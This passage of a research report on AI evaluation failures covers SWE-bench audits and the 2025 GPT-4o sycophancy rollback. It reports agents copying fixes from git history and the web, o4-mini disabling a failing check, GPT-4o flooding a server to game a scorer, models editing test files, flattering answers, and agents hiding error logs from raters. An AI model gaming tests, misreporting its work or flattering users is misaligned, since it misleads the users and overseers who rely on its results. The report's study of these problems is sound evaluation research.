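The set of passed tasks also changed. A model that stops copying may fail a task it would otherwise have passed, which removes that task from its results. This happened with Fable 5.1, which passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5. Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 committed violations on 24 (67%), compared with 11% for Fable 5.1, so the changing set accounts for only a small part of the fall.

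Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one. A task counted as a violation if any passing attempt was a violation, so the extra attempts probably raised Opus 4.7's rate and made the increase to Fable 5 look smaller than it was. The tasks also seem unrepresentative, so the percentages should not be read as rates for the whole benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed all 104 of its tasks, whereas the best models' scores on the full public set rose from 23% to 80% over eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

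The human check on the labels was small. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs. When they had only to decide whether a pass was legitimate or unearned, they agreed on 34, or 87%. But if most runs belong under one label, two people will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

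A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here it was 0.25, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement. With all three labels, the reviewers agreed on 31 runs, and kappa was 0.54. The same reviewer was harsher in every disagreement, which suggests that the two had different standards for a legitimate pass. The AI judges matched the human label in all 31 runs on which the reviewers agreed, but those were presumably the easier cases. The check supports the judges more on clear violations, such as displaying the fix and copying it, than on the distinction between a poor solution and an unearned pass.

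### Why copying a correct patch is a failure of measurement

A patch copied from the project's own history usually works, which is enough for someone who only wants the bug fixed. But people use benchmark scores to predict how well an agent will fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet. Those bugs have no patch to copy, so a pass earned by copying is worthless as evidence for that prediction, even when the patch is correct. *Background*, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), adds that such passes make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that do the work as intended.

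If an agent passes by finding an existing fix, its score is not a valid measure of its ability to solve problems. Sensible engineers do look for an existing fix before writing a new one, and an evaluation of how well agents use the resources around them might reasonably allow it. This matters when judging whether the agent did anything wrong, especially if nobody told it not to look.

CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the measurement, whether or not the model understood that purpose. Luo and colleagues require evidence of intent for a violation but not for an unearned pass. The broader category, which includes unintentional cases, matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a score, while intent matters more to someone who wants to know how the agent will behave elsewhere.

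### Cursor's re-runs without access to the answers

An agent that passed by copying the answer might also have passed without copying. The coding-software company Cursor tested this in June 2026 by removing access to the answers and rerunning the benchmarks.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of 731 runs on SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. An AI auditor read each run without knowing whether it had passed. In 57% of all runs, the agent had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the git history. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

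The environment sometimes revealed that a fix existed. In a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing program, the agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on its machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and began to search for the fix.

For the re-runs, Cursor deleted each project's history before the agent started and blocked internet access except to approved software package sources. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points and Composer 2.5 lost 7.5, while OpenAI's models generally lost less.

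These figures suggest that Opus 4.8 could have solved roughly three quarters of the tasks it passed by copying. If 63% of its passes were copied, it passed about 55% of all tasks by copying and 32% without. Under the stricter conditions it passed 73%. Assuming it still passed the same 32%, the other 41 points came from tasks it had previously passed by copying, which is about three quarters of the 55. Most of its original passes were still poor evidence of this ability, because they were copied.

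The estimate is approximate because results vary between runs and blocking the internet can also remove legitimate help. Jain also notes that the agent copied more often when instructed to work without stopping. Cursor used environments from before the SWE-bench maintainers removed future git history.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding product, competes with the companies whose models it tested, and recommends its own benchmark, CursorBench, as less vulnerable because it uses private code. But Cursor also reported the largest loss on SWE-bench Pro for its own model. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from project histories.

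### Cheating in CAISI's evaluation logs

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, searched the records of its past evaluations for cheating and published the results in November 2025. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote the overview, distinguish two kinds. In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, the model's reward hacking targets the automated scoring.

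CAISI found that o3 had downloaded the newest version of a program to read how somebody had fixed the bug it was working on. In another task, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it turned off the check and passed. Looking up the fix could still leave a user with a working program, whereas turning off the check leaves the bug in place and removes the warning.

In a third example, a cybersecurity benchmark required agents to exploit a specified vulnerability to produce a certain effect, such as making a server stop responding. GPT-4o sent the server an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding. The scoring software checked only whether the server still responded.

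Hamin and Edelman report that cheating produced a successful result in at least 4.8% of the records for that benchmark. The figures for SWE-bench Verified were much lower, at 0.1% for looking up newer code and 0.2% for turning off checks. These are lower bounds. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that several AI reviewers scored each record, and CAISI reported a detection only if their average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. People then confirmed the cases in which cheating had succeeded.

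CAISI's count and Cursor's 63% differ but may both be right, because CAISI examined older models on a different benchmark, and Cursor also found almost no effect for a model only a few versions older than Opus 4.8. CAISI's reviewers found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, several models edited the test files, which gained them nothing because the benchmark restores those files before scoring. A count of successful cheating therefore depends on both how often models try and how well the evaluators have protected the task.

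CAISI also found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. It had allowed access so that agents could install software packages. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, it now runs coding evaluations offline and has rewritten some instructions that were unclear about what was allowed. On a set of hacking challenges, nobody had told the models not to look up the answers online.

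### A repair that blocked the exploit but left the answer reachable

Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks to see what it takes to stop agents from copying. In the first, from Ansible, a program for managing computers, an agent had found the fix in the git history. Removing that history stopped the copying, and new runs produced legitimate passes. The task's configuration also referred to the fix, but in a setting that the benchmark software never used, so deleting only that reference would have looked like a repair but had no effect.

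In the second task, agents had to write a description of an industrial robot from a set of 3D parts. Three models had instead downloaded an existing description, each from a different website. Blocking the websites one by one would have left others available, so the researchers cut off internet access. Each model then had three new attempts, and the only pass was one attempt by Fable 5. That run contained extensive geometric work, and the judges found the pass legitimate.

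The third repair failed at first, although it passed the usual check. The researchers blocked the git command that an agent had used to view the protected material, and when they repeated the recorded command, it no longer retrieved anything. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and one of seven agent attempts at the repaired task found and read it. The researchers deleted the copy and ran the task again with two models. No attempt reached the protected material, and one passed legitimately.

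Rerunning a recorded exploit tests only whether that exploit still works. Letting agents look for other exploits can reveal whether they can still get the answer. A repair tested only against the old exploit can therefore be a false pass, because agents may still get the answer another way.

However, a few new attempts are weak evidence that no leak remains. If each attempt had a one-in-seven chance of finding a remaining leak, eight attempts would all miss it 29% of the time. Luo and colleagues therefore claim only that no attempt they ran after the final repairs reached the protected material.

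### Whether maintainers would accept the code

An honest run can still produce poor code, so METR's audit, published in March 2026, asked the software's maintainers whether they would accept the agents' patches. This audit would catch different failures from Scale AI's, in which a bad but honest patch might count as legitimate. It could miss a patch copied from the project's history, because the maintainers have already accepted that code. Copying probably had little effect on METR's results, because its patches came from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up without internet access or later git history, though older runs may have differed.

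METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests had rejected good work. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason.

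Maintainers often disagree about code, so METR also had them review 47 patches by human developers that the projects had accepted in the past. They accepted only 68% of these. METR used this as the standard for a good patch and adjusted the models' results accordingly:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

If the maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate would thus be 50%. METR counted any patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected.

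After the adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed. The underlying counts suggest a slightly lower share, about 43%. The five models attempted 95 tasks each and passed 265 of 475, or 56%, and subtracting 24 points leaves an acceptance rate of 32%. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, so the maintainers rejected more than 60% of the passing patches, compared with 32% of the human-written ones.

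How many of these were false passes depends on what the user wanted from the patch. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that did not follow the project's conventions. Such a patch may still fix the bug, though it can make later work on the project harder. They rejected others because they did not fix the reported problem or broke something else. Those were false passes even for a user who cared only about whether the program worked. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that many rejections were for basic functional errors.

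The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the main problem. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the test score rose but the acceptance rate hardly changed, because patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

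The comparison between the agents' patches and human ones is uneven because each agent submitted a single attempt, while the human patches were the versions that projects finally accepted. Human developers usually revise their work after a review, and the agents had no chance to do so. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

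The reviews also differed from ordinary ones. The issues were old, and the maintainers could not run the usual automatic checks, although they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. They might have recognised some of the human patches. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for models of late 2026.

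METR also found that maintainers' acceptance rates were rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but it calls this evidence weak. When METR counted only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, well within the margin of error. The gap between test scores and acceptance rates at any one time is better established, since it appeared in all three projects.

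### Wrong patches that stronger tests reject

Stronger tests check less than maintainers do, because they can catch broken functions but not poor style. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified. Some covered code that the original tests never ran. To find subtler gaps, they had a model write plausible but wrong patches, kept those that passed, and added tests to reject them.

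One task required a change to how Django, a web framework, hands a password to a database program. The password had to be text, so the developers' fix converted it first. Twenty-five of the agents' patches left out the conversion but still passed, because the original test used only a text password. They failed a new test that used a number as the password.

The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 passing patches, and 2,184 of these (about 20%) failed the new tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Some of the rejected patches may have been valid, because a generated test can check for behaviour that the issue didn't specify. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by loosening tests that rejected patches equivalent to the developers' own.

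The 20% is compatible with METR's figure because Yu and colleagues tested different agents on all 500 tasks and looked only for wrong behaviour. Wu, Feng and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and benchmarks of this kind in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). They declined to calculate one overall rate of wrong patches because each result depends on which patches the researchers examined and how they judged correctness.

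### Tests that reject valid work

The tests also reject some correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. About a third of the 138 had tests that required one particular way of writing the fix, and about a fifth had tests for features that the description never mentioned.

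In one task, the agent had to make a program display the data types that programmers had written into their code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. A patch that solved the problem with a differently named function failed before the tests could check what it did. In another task, the tests covered three problems that the developers had fixed at once, but the description mentioned only one.

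OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review had flagged 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and human engineers had flagged 249. The engineers chose tests that were too weak as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI has an interest in how people judge benchmarks on which its models compete, and according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, it announced the review as it released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's list of faults also omits solutions left within the agent's reach, which GPT-5.6 Sol used to obtain most of its passes in Scale AI's sample.

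Independent researchers have since also found many overly strict tests. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI judges look for tests that would reject a reasonable, correct fix. The judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. When checked on tasks with known answers, the judges found 89% of the overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound tasks.

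Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and rescored 2,186 failed patches with the new versions. 61% passed, though some may have done so because the new tests were too lenient. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests also passed. The flagged tests had probably rejected many valid patches, but the 61% figure likely overstates how many.

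METR found this problem much less often than OpenAI did. Its maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. That sample is small, and OpenAI had deliberately chosen tasks that were hard for its model, where faulty tests are more likely. If METR missed some valid patches, the agents' true success rates were higher than it estimated, but its finding about the patches that passed would not change.

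Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected patches partly cancel out in a total score. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered the leading agents' scores by 14.6 points on average, while counting the patches that passed Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise scores by about 7 to 12 points. A score could therefore be roughly right even if many of the verdicts behind it were wrong, but that would not help a developer who relied on a wrongly accepted patch.

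Overly strict tests also favour agents that already know the answer. An agent working only from the description has little reason to choose the name `get_annotation`, but one that has seen the developers' patch can copy it. Memorised material can give an agent the same advantage. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible from the description.

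## The ChatGPT update that testers' metrics approved and OpenAI withdrew

Test suites are the usual way to evaluate coding agents, but much of what people ask chatbots for can't be tested this way, so companies also rely on what users think of the answers. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It released the update, then began withdrawing it four days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

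OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI regarded this as a possible safety problem, partly because many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### How the training changed

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, the company tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in a single model. The model first learns from example answers written by people or existing models. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, where several reward signals score its answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

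The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger.

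A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are

honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The honest answer scores higher as long as w, the weight on approval, is below about 29%. A change that gives approval a weight of 15% leaves the honest answer well ahead, at 0.74 against about 0.65. A second change of the same size would look equally safe if tested separately. With both changes, approval has a weight of 30% and the flattering answer scores slightly higher, at 0.69 against 0.68. OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

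### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before the launch. Its offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts to measure mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused on harm a malicious user could do with the model, and also covered answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also had some tests for invented facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

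The third check was an A/B test, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares the results with those from the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. Finally, in-house experts talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

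None of these checks measured sycophancy. A model has little opportunity to flatter anyone when solving a mathematics problem, and tests for malicious use do not detect harm to well-meaning users. The A/B test did record how people reacted to flattery, but OpenAI treated a favourable reaction as a sign of quality. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up ratings as a reward in training and then used the same kind of rating to check the result, so any bias towards agreeable answers would have raised the score in both training and testing.

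The A/B result was therefore weak evidence. Users would probably have liked the model whether it had become more useful or more flattering, so their approval could not show which had happened. The experts' unease was vague but more informative, because a model that was simply better would have been less likely to cause it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the experts' impressions alone. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

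This was what Bajaj calls incidental blindness, since people already knew how to build the missing check. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Well before the update, outside researchers had found sycophancy in five AI assistants, two of them OpenAI's, and published their tests (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*).

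### How OpenAI noticed

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Over the weekend its staff monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

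OpenAI does not say which of these signals was decisive. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it thanks everyone who had spoken up, which suggests that people's comments about the model mattered more than the ratings. The release also reached far more people than the A/B test had, as ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

A milder version of the update would probably have gone unnoticed. Even this one passed the formal checks, so catching the problem depended on experts or users finding the model's behaviour odd. People notice a sudden change more easily than a gradual one because they remember how the model behaved the week before.

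A later experiment suggests that users may not object even to strong sycophancy if they have no other version to compare it with. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers had instructed one version to agree with users even at the expense of accuracy. Its ratings for respect, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly from the ordinary model's.

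After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned trials in which volunteers could comment on a model before its release, and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### How people rate answers that take their side

The GPT-4o update is a single case, but Cheng, Lee and colleagues found similar reactions in controlled experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The prompts included ordinary requests for advice, descriptions of harmful or illegal acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

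The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, a figure that seems to be in percentage points. The researchers chose only Reddit posts in which other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human rate for those posts was zero and a relative increase can't be calculated. The models sided with the posters in 51% of these cases. When the models took a clear position on a harmful act, they endorsed it 47% of the time. For ordinary advice, people endorsed 39% of the actions and the models' rate was 48% higher, which means about 87% if that difference is also in percentage points.

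Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, with the analysis fixed in advance, on 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the author of one of four Reddit posts and read a single reply, which either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the readers who had judged it to be wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds of chat. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after an affirming reply than after a disapproving one.

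| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

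In the live chats, participants' belief that they were right rose by about 25%, and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10%. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an affirming reply.

A warmer or more machine-like tone made no detectable difference to these judgments. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not make it less persuasive. Participants often described the affirming AI as "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, people who saw their adviser as more objective were influenced more. Users who mistake agreement for impartiality have no reason to give it a low rating.

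The imagined conflicts are clearer evidence of a false pass, because readers had judged the author to be in the wrong and participants still rated the reply that said otherwise more highly. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been right. Some participants may have behaved well, in which case affirming them was correct and their greater confidence was not a mistake.

All three experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. The difference in ratings could therefore arise because people enjoy agreement or because they dislike criticism.

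Naveed and Fain's experiment suggests that criticism accounts for much of the difference. They told another of their four versions to put accuracy first and to disagree when appropriate, while remaining respectful. On five-point scales, people rated it 0.78 lower than the ordinary model for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The more sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary model, though with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small gain. The accuracy instructions may have changed the model's tone as well as how often it disagreed. But if the pattern holds, a company with an already agreeable model gains little approval by making it more flattering and loses approval by making it correct people more often.

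### Raters with no stake in the answer

Sycophantic answers can also win over people who are not being flattered. Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a collection that Anthropic had used to train its models, in which people had marked the more helpful answer of each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as whether they were truthful, polite or in line with the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the choice:

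chance that a person prefers answer A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature than answer B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if there is no difference. Each α estimates the effect of one feature with the others held constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

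Sharma, Tong and colleagues then tested this preference on 266 common misconceptions. They compared a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with the misconception to a bare correction and to a correction that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time.

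The 95% figure overstates the problem, because a correction without an explanation is a poor answer even if it is true. The sycophantic answers were also unusually persuasive, since the researchers selected each one from 4,096 attempts by its reward-model score. The 45% figure is more worrying because the user would have received a good explanation if the reward model had scored it higher.

Human raters did better but had a similar weakness. Five crowd-workers judged each pair of answers without internet access. They tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions, so neither answer flattered them. When they chose wrongly, it was probably because they could not tell which answer was true. Better-informed raters could reduce such errors, but they would not change how a user feels about being corrected.

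Approval is also unlikely to be the only source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small open models. Training on people's preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models had acquired most of their sycophancy earlier, from general text and example answers.

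This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, which concerns a change in reward signals for a much larger product. Earlier training can make a model sycophantic, and reward signals can then weaken or strengthen that tendency. A developer who removed user ratings from the training would therefore still have to deal with any sycophancy the model had already learned.

### Ratings of conversations that could mislead users

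Experiments like these use prompts chosen by researchers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use through an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They searched for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. In some, Claude validated a user's elaborate story of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote complete messages to a partner or relative, which the user apparently sent unchanged.

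Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could seriously distort the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

The researchers also examined a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but were substantially below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its value judgments and there were signs of harm.

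These low ratings are less informative than they appear, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who say they regret something tend to rate it low. One group of users, for example, had sent messages that Claude drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me". The high ratings for false beliefs do not have this problem, because most users in the cases the researchers found still held the belief when the conversation ended and so had no reason to complain.

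The study cannot show that people prefer the harmful answer to a better one, because nobody rated an alternative reply to the same message. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. The researchers did use one of Anthropic's reward models to compare answers to the same prompt, with 360 invented prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Picking the answer it scored highest out of as many as 32 barely changed the share of harmful answers. So the reward model did not favor harmful answers, as the user ratings appeared to, but it did not select against them either.

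### Sycophancy in the models of late 2026

Models have improved most at sticking to a correct answer when a user challenges it. In earlier research cited by *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), asking "are you sure?" made ten models change their answers 46% of the time on average. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They found that the tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged had largely disappeared from newer models, by which they mean that at most a fifth of the original effect remained.

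However, the tendency to judge work more favourably when the user says they like it was one of only three findings that had grown stronger. Naveed and Fain also found it in GPT-5.4-mini. When a user said "I really like" a poem, argument or mathematical solution, the model's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the cases where an AI judge detected a difference. Even when instructed to put accuracy first, the model did this 65.2% of the time.

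The same model could still be swayed by a user who kept pushing. After repeated challenges on questions about common misconceptions, the ordinary version ended with the right answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the accuracy-first version and 8.7% for the version told to agree with users. All of them did about equally well on a general knowledge test without any pressure, so the differences came from how they responded to the user.

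This is compatible with Queen and Zou's result, because GPT-5.4-mini is a small model that predates OpenAI's GPT-6 series, and several challenges are harder to withstand than one. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research in which persistent users got chatbots to repeat obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat. The University of Cincinnati, where some of the researchers work, says AI companies have since made substantial changes.

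Developers' efforts may have contributed to the improvement, but these results cannot show how much. Queen and Zou group abandoning correct answers with failures of ability, such as miscounting letters, that have faded as models became more capable. This form of sycophancy is also easier to test for than excessive praise, because a developer can compare the final answer with a known correct one. A poem has no correct review, so a developer must ask a person or an AI judge whether the praise was excessive.

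Sycophancy scores are imprecise. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* cites research showing that measured sycophancy changes substantially when a user phrases the same claim as a question instead of a statement. It also points out that researchers often rely on AI judges without checking whether people would call the same answers sycophantic.

### When approval is good evidence

Developers can still learn something from users' approval, because one thing people want from a chatbot is to feel respected and supported. Someone who describes a bereavement may need sympathy more than an assessment of how they handled it. An accurate chatbot may also do people little good if they find it disrespectful and stop using it.

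The evidence of harm is limited too. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do immediately after an exchange, and did not check later whether they apologised or whether the relationship suffered. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their four versions in how often people changed their opinions. In a second experiment, 198 people each wrote two emails with feedback from one of the versions. The emails improved by similar amounts whichever version people used, though the tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

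A thumbs-down may be more useful than a thumbs-up. OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it can help developers find failures that users noticed. A thumbs-up shows that the user was satisfied, but users are also satisfied with wrong answers they believe are right.

People's approval might be more reliable if they were asked after acting on the advice. The Claude users who regretted sending a message could tell by then that the advice had been bad, and OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction follows the same reasoning. Waiting would help less with false beliefs, because some Claude users ended relationships or lost money over a false belief they had adopted, and most of them still believed it.

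## Whether training on approval teaches models to mislead the judge

User ratings helped make GPT-4o more flattering because people liked agreeable answers. Training on approval could also have a worse effect, making a model better at getting wrong answers past the people who judge it. This could happen if a model is rated as highly for hiding a mistake as for avoiding it, and hiding is easier. Its ratings would then rise while its failures became harder to catch.

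### Raters who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically when training on approval should teach a model to mislead its raters. They considered raters who see only part of what an AI system did, such as ChatGPT users who rate answers without seeing the web pages the model read. These raters have to guess the rest, and Lang and colleagues assume that raters score the work by its average value over everything they think might have happened. Ordinary RLHF treats the ratings as if the raters had seen everything, so it rewards work for how good it looks to them.

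In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a set of programming tools that needs those drivers. The rater sees only a log. If the CUDA installation fails, the agent can discard the error messages, and the log then looks the same as if the agent had stopped after installing the drivers.

Suppose the log doesn't mention CUDA, and the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. With the values that Lang and colleagues use, and a penalty of 1 point for hiding an error, the outcomes compare as follows:

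| Outcome after the drivers are in place | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | 11 | 11 |
| Agent stops without trying CUDA | 1 | 0.4 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | 0.4 |

The rater's 0.4 is 90% of 1 plus 10% of −5. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that shows its errors averages 3.5 points, and the rater's estimate is also 3.5. An agent that hides them averages 3.0, but the rater's estimate is 5.7, so training on the ratings favours hiding. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the ratings rise, and so does the amount by which the rater overestimates the work. Their definition does not require intent to deceive.

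Mild suspicion doesn't solve the problem, because in this example hiding errors benefits the agent unless the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely. This calculation assumes that the rater never learns. If the agent always tries CUDA and always hides its errors, every log that omits CUDA hides a failure. A rater who discovered this would score such logs at −5, and hiding errors would no longer benefit the agent. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears for a rater who knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly, though they consider such a rater unrealistic.

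Too much suspicion causes a different failure, called overjustification, in which the agent does worse work in order to make its good work visible. In a second example, an agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message. The agent can produce a long log that proves success, but the user would rather not read it. Suppose that installing NumPy earns 5 points, a failed attempt loses 1, the long log takes off 1, and half of all attempts succeed. Installing quietly is best, averaging 2 points. But a rater who sees no message and thinks there is only a 10% chance that NumPy is installed gives a quiet success just 0.5 points. Installing with the long log averages 1.5 points, and the rater scores it at 1.5, so training favours it.

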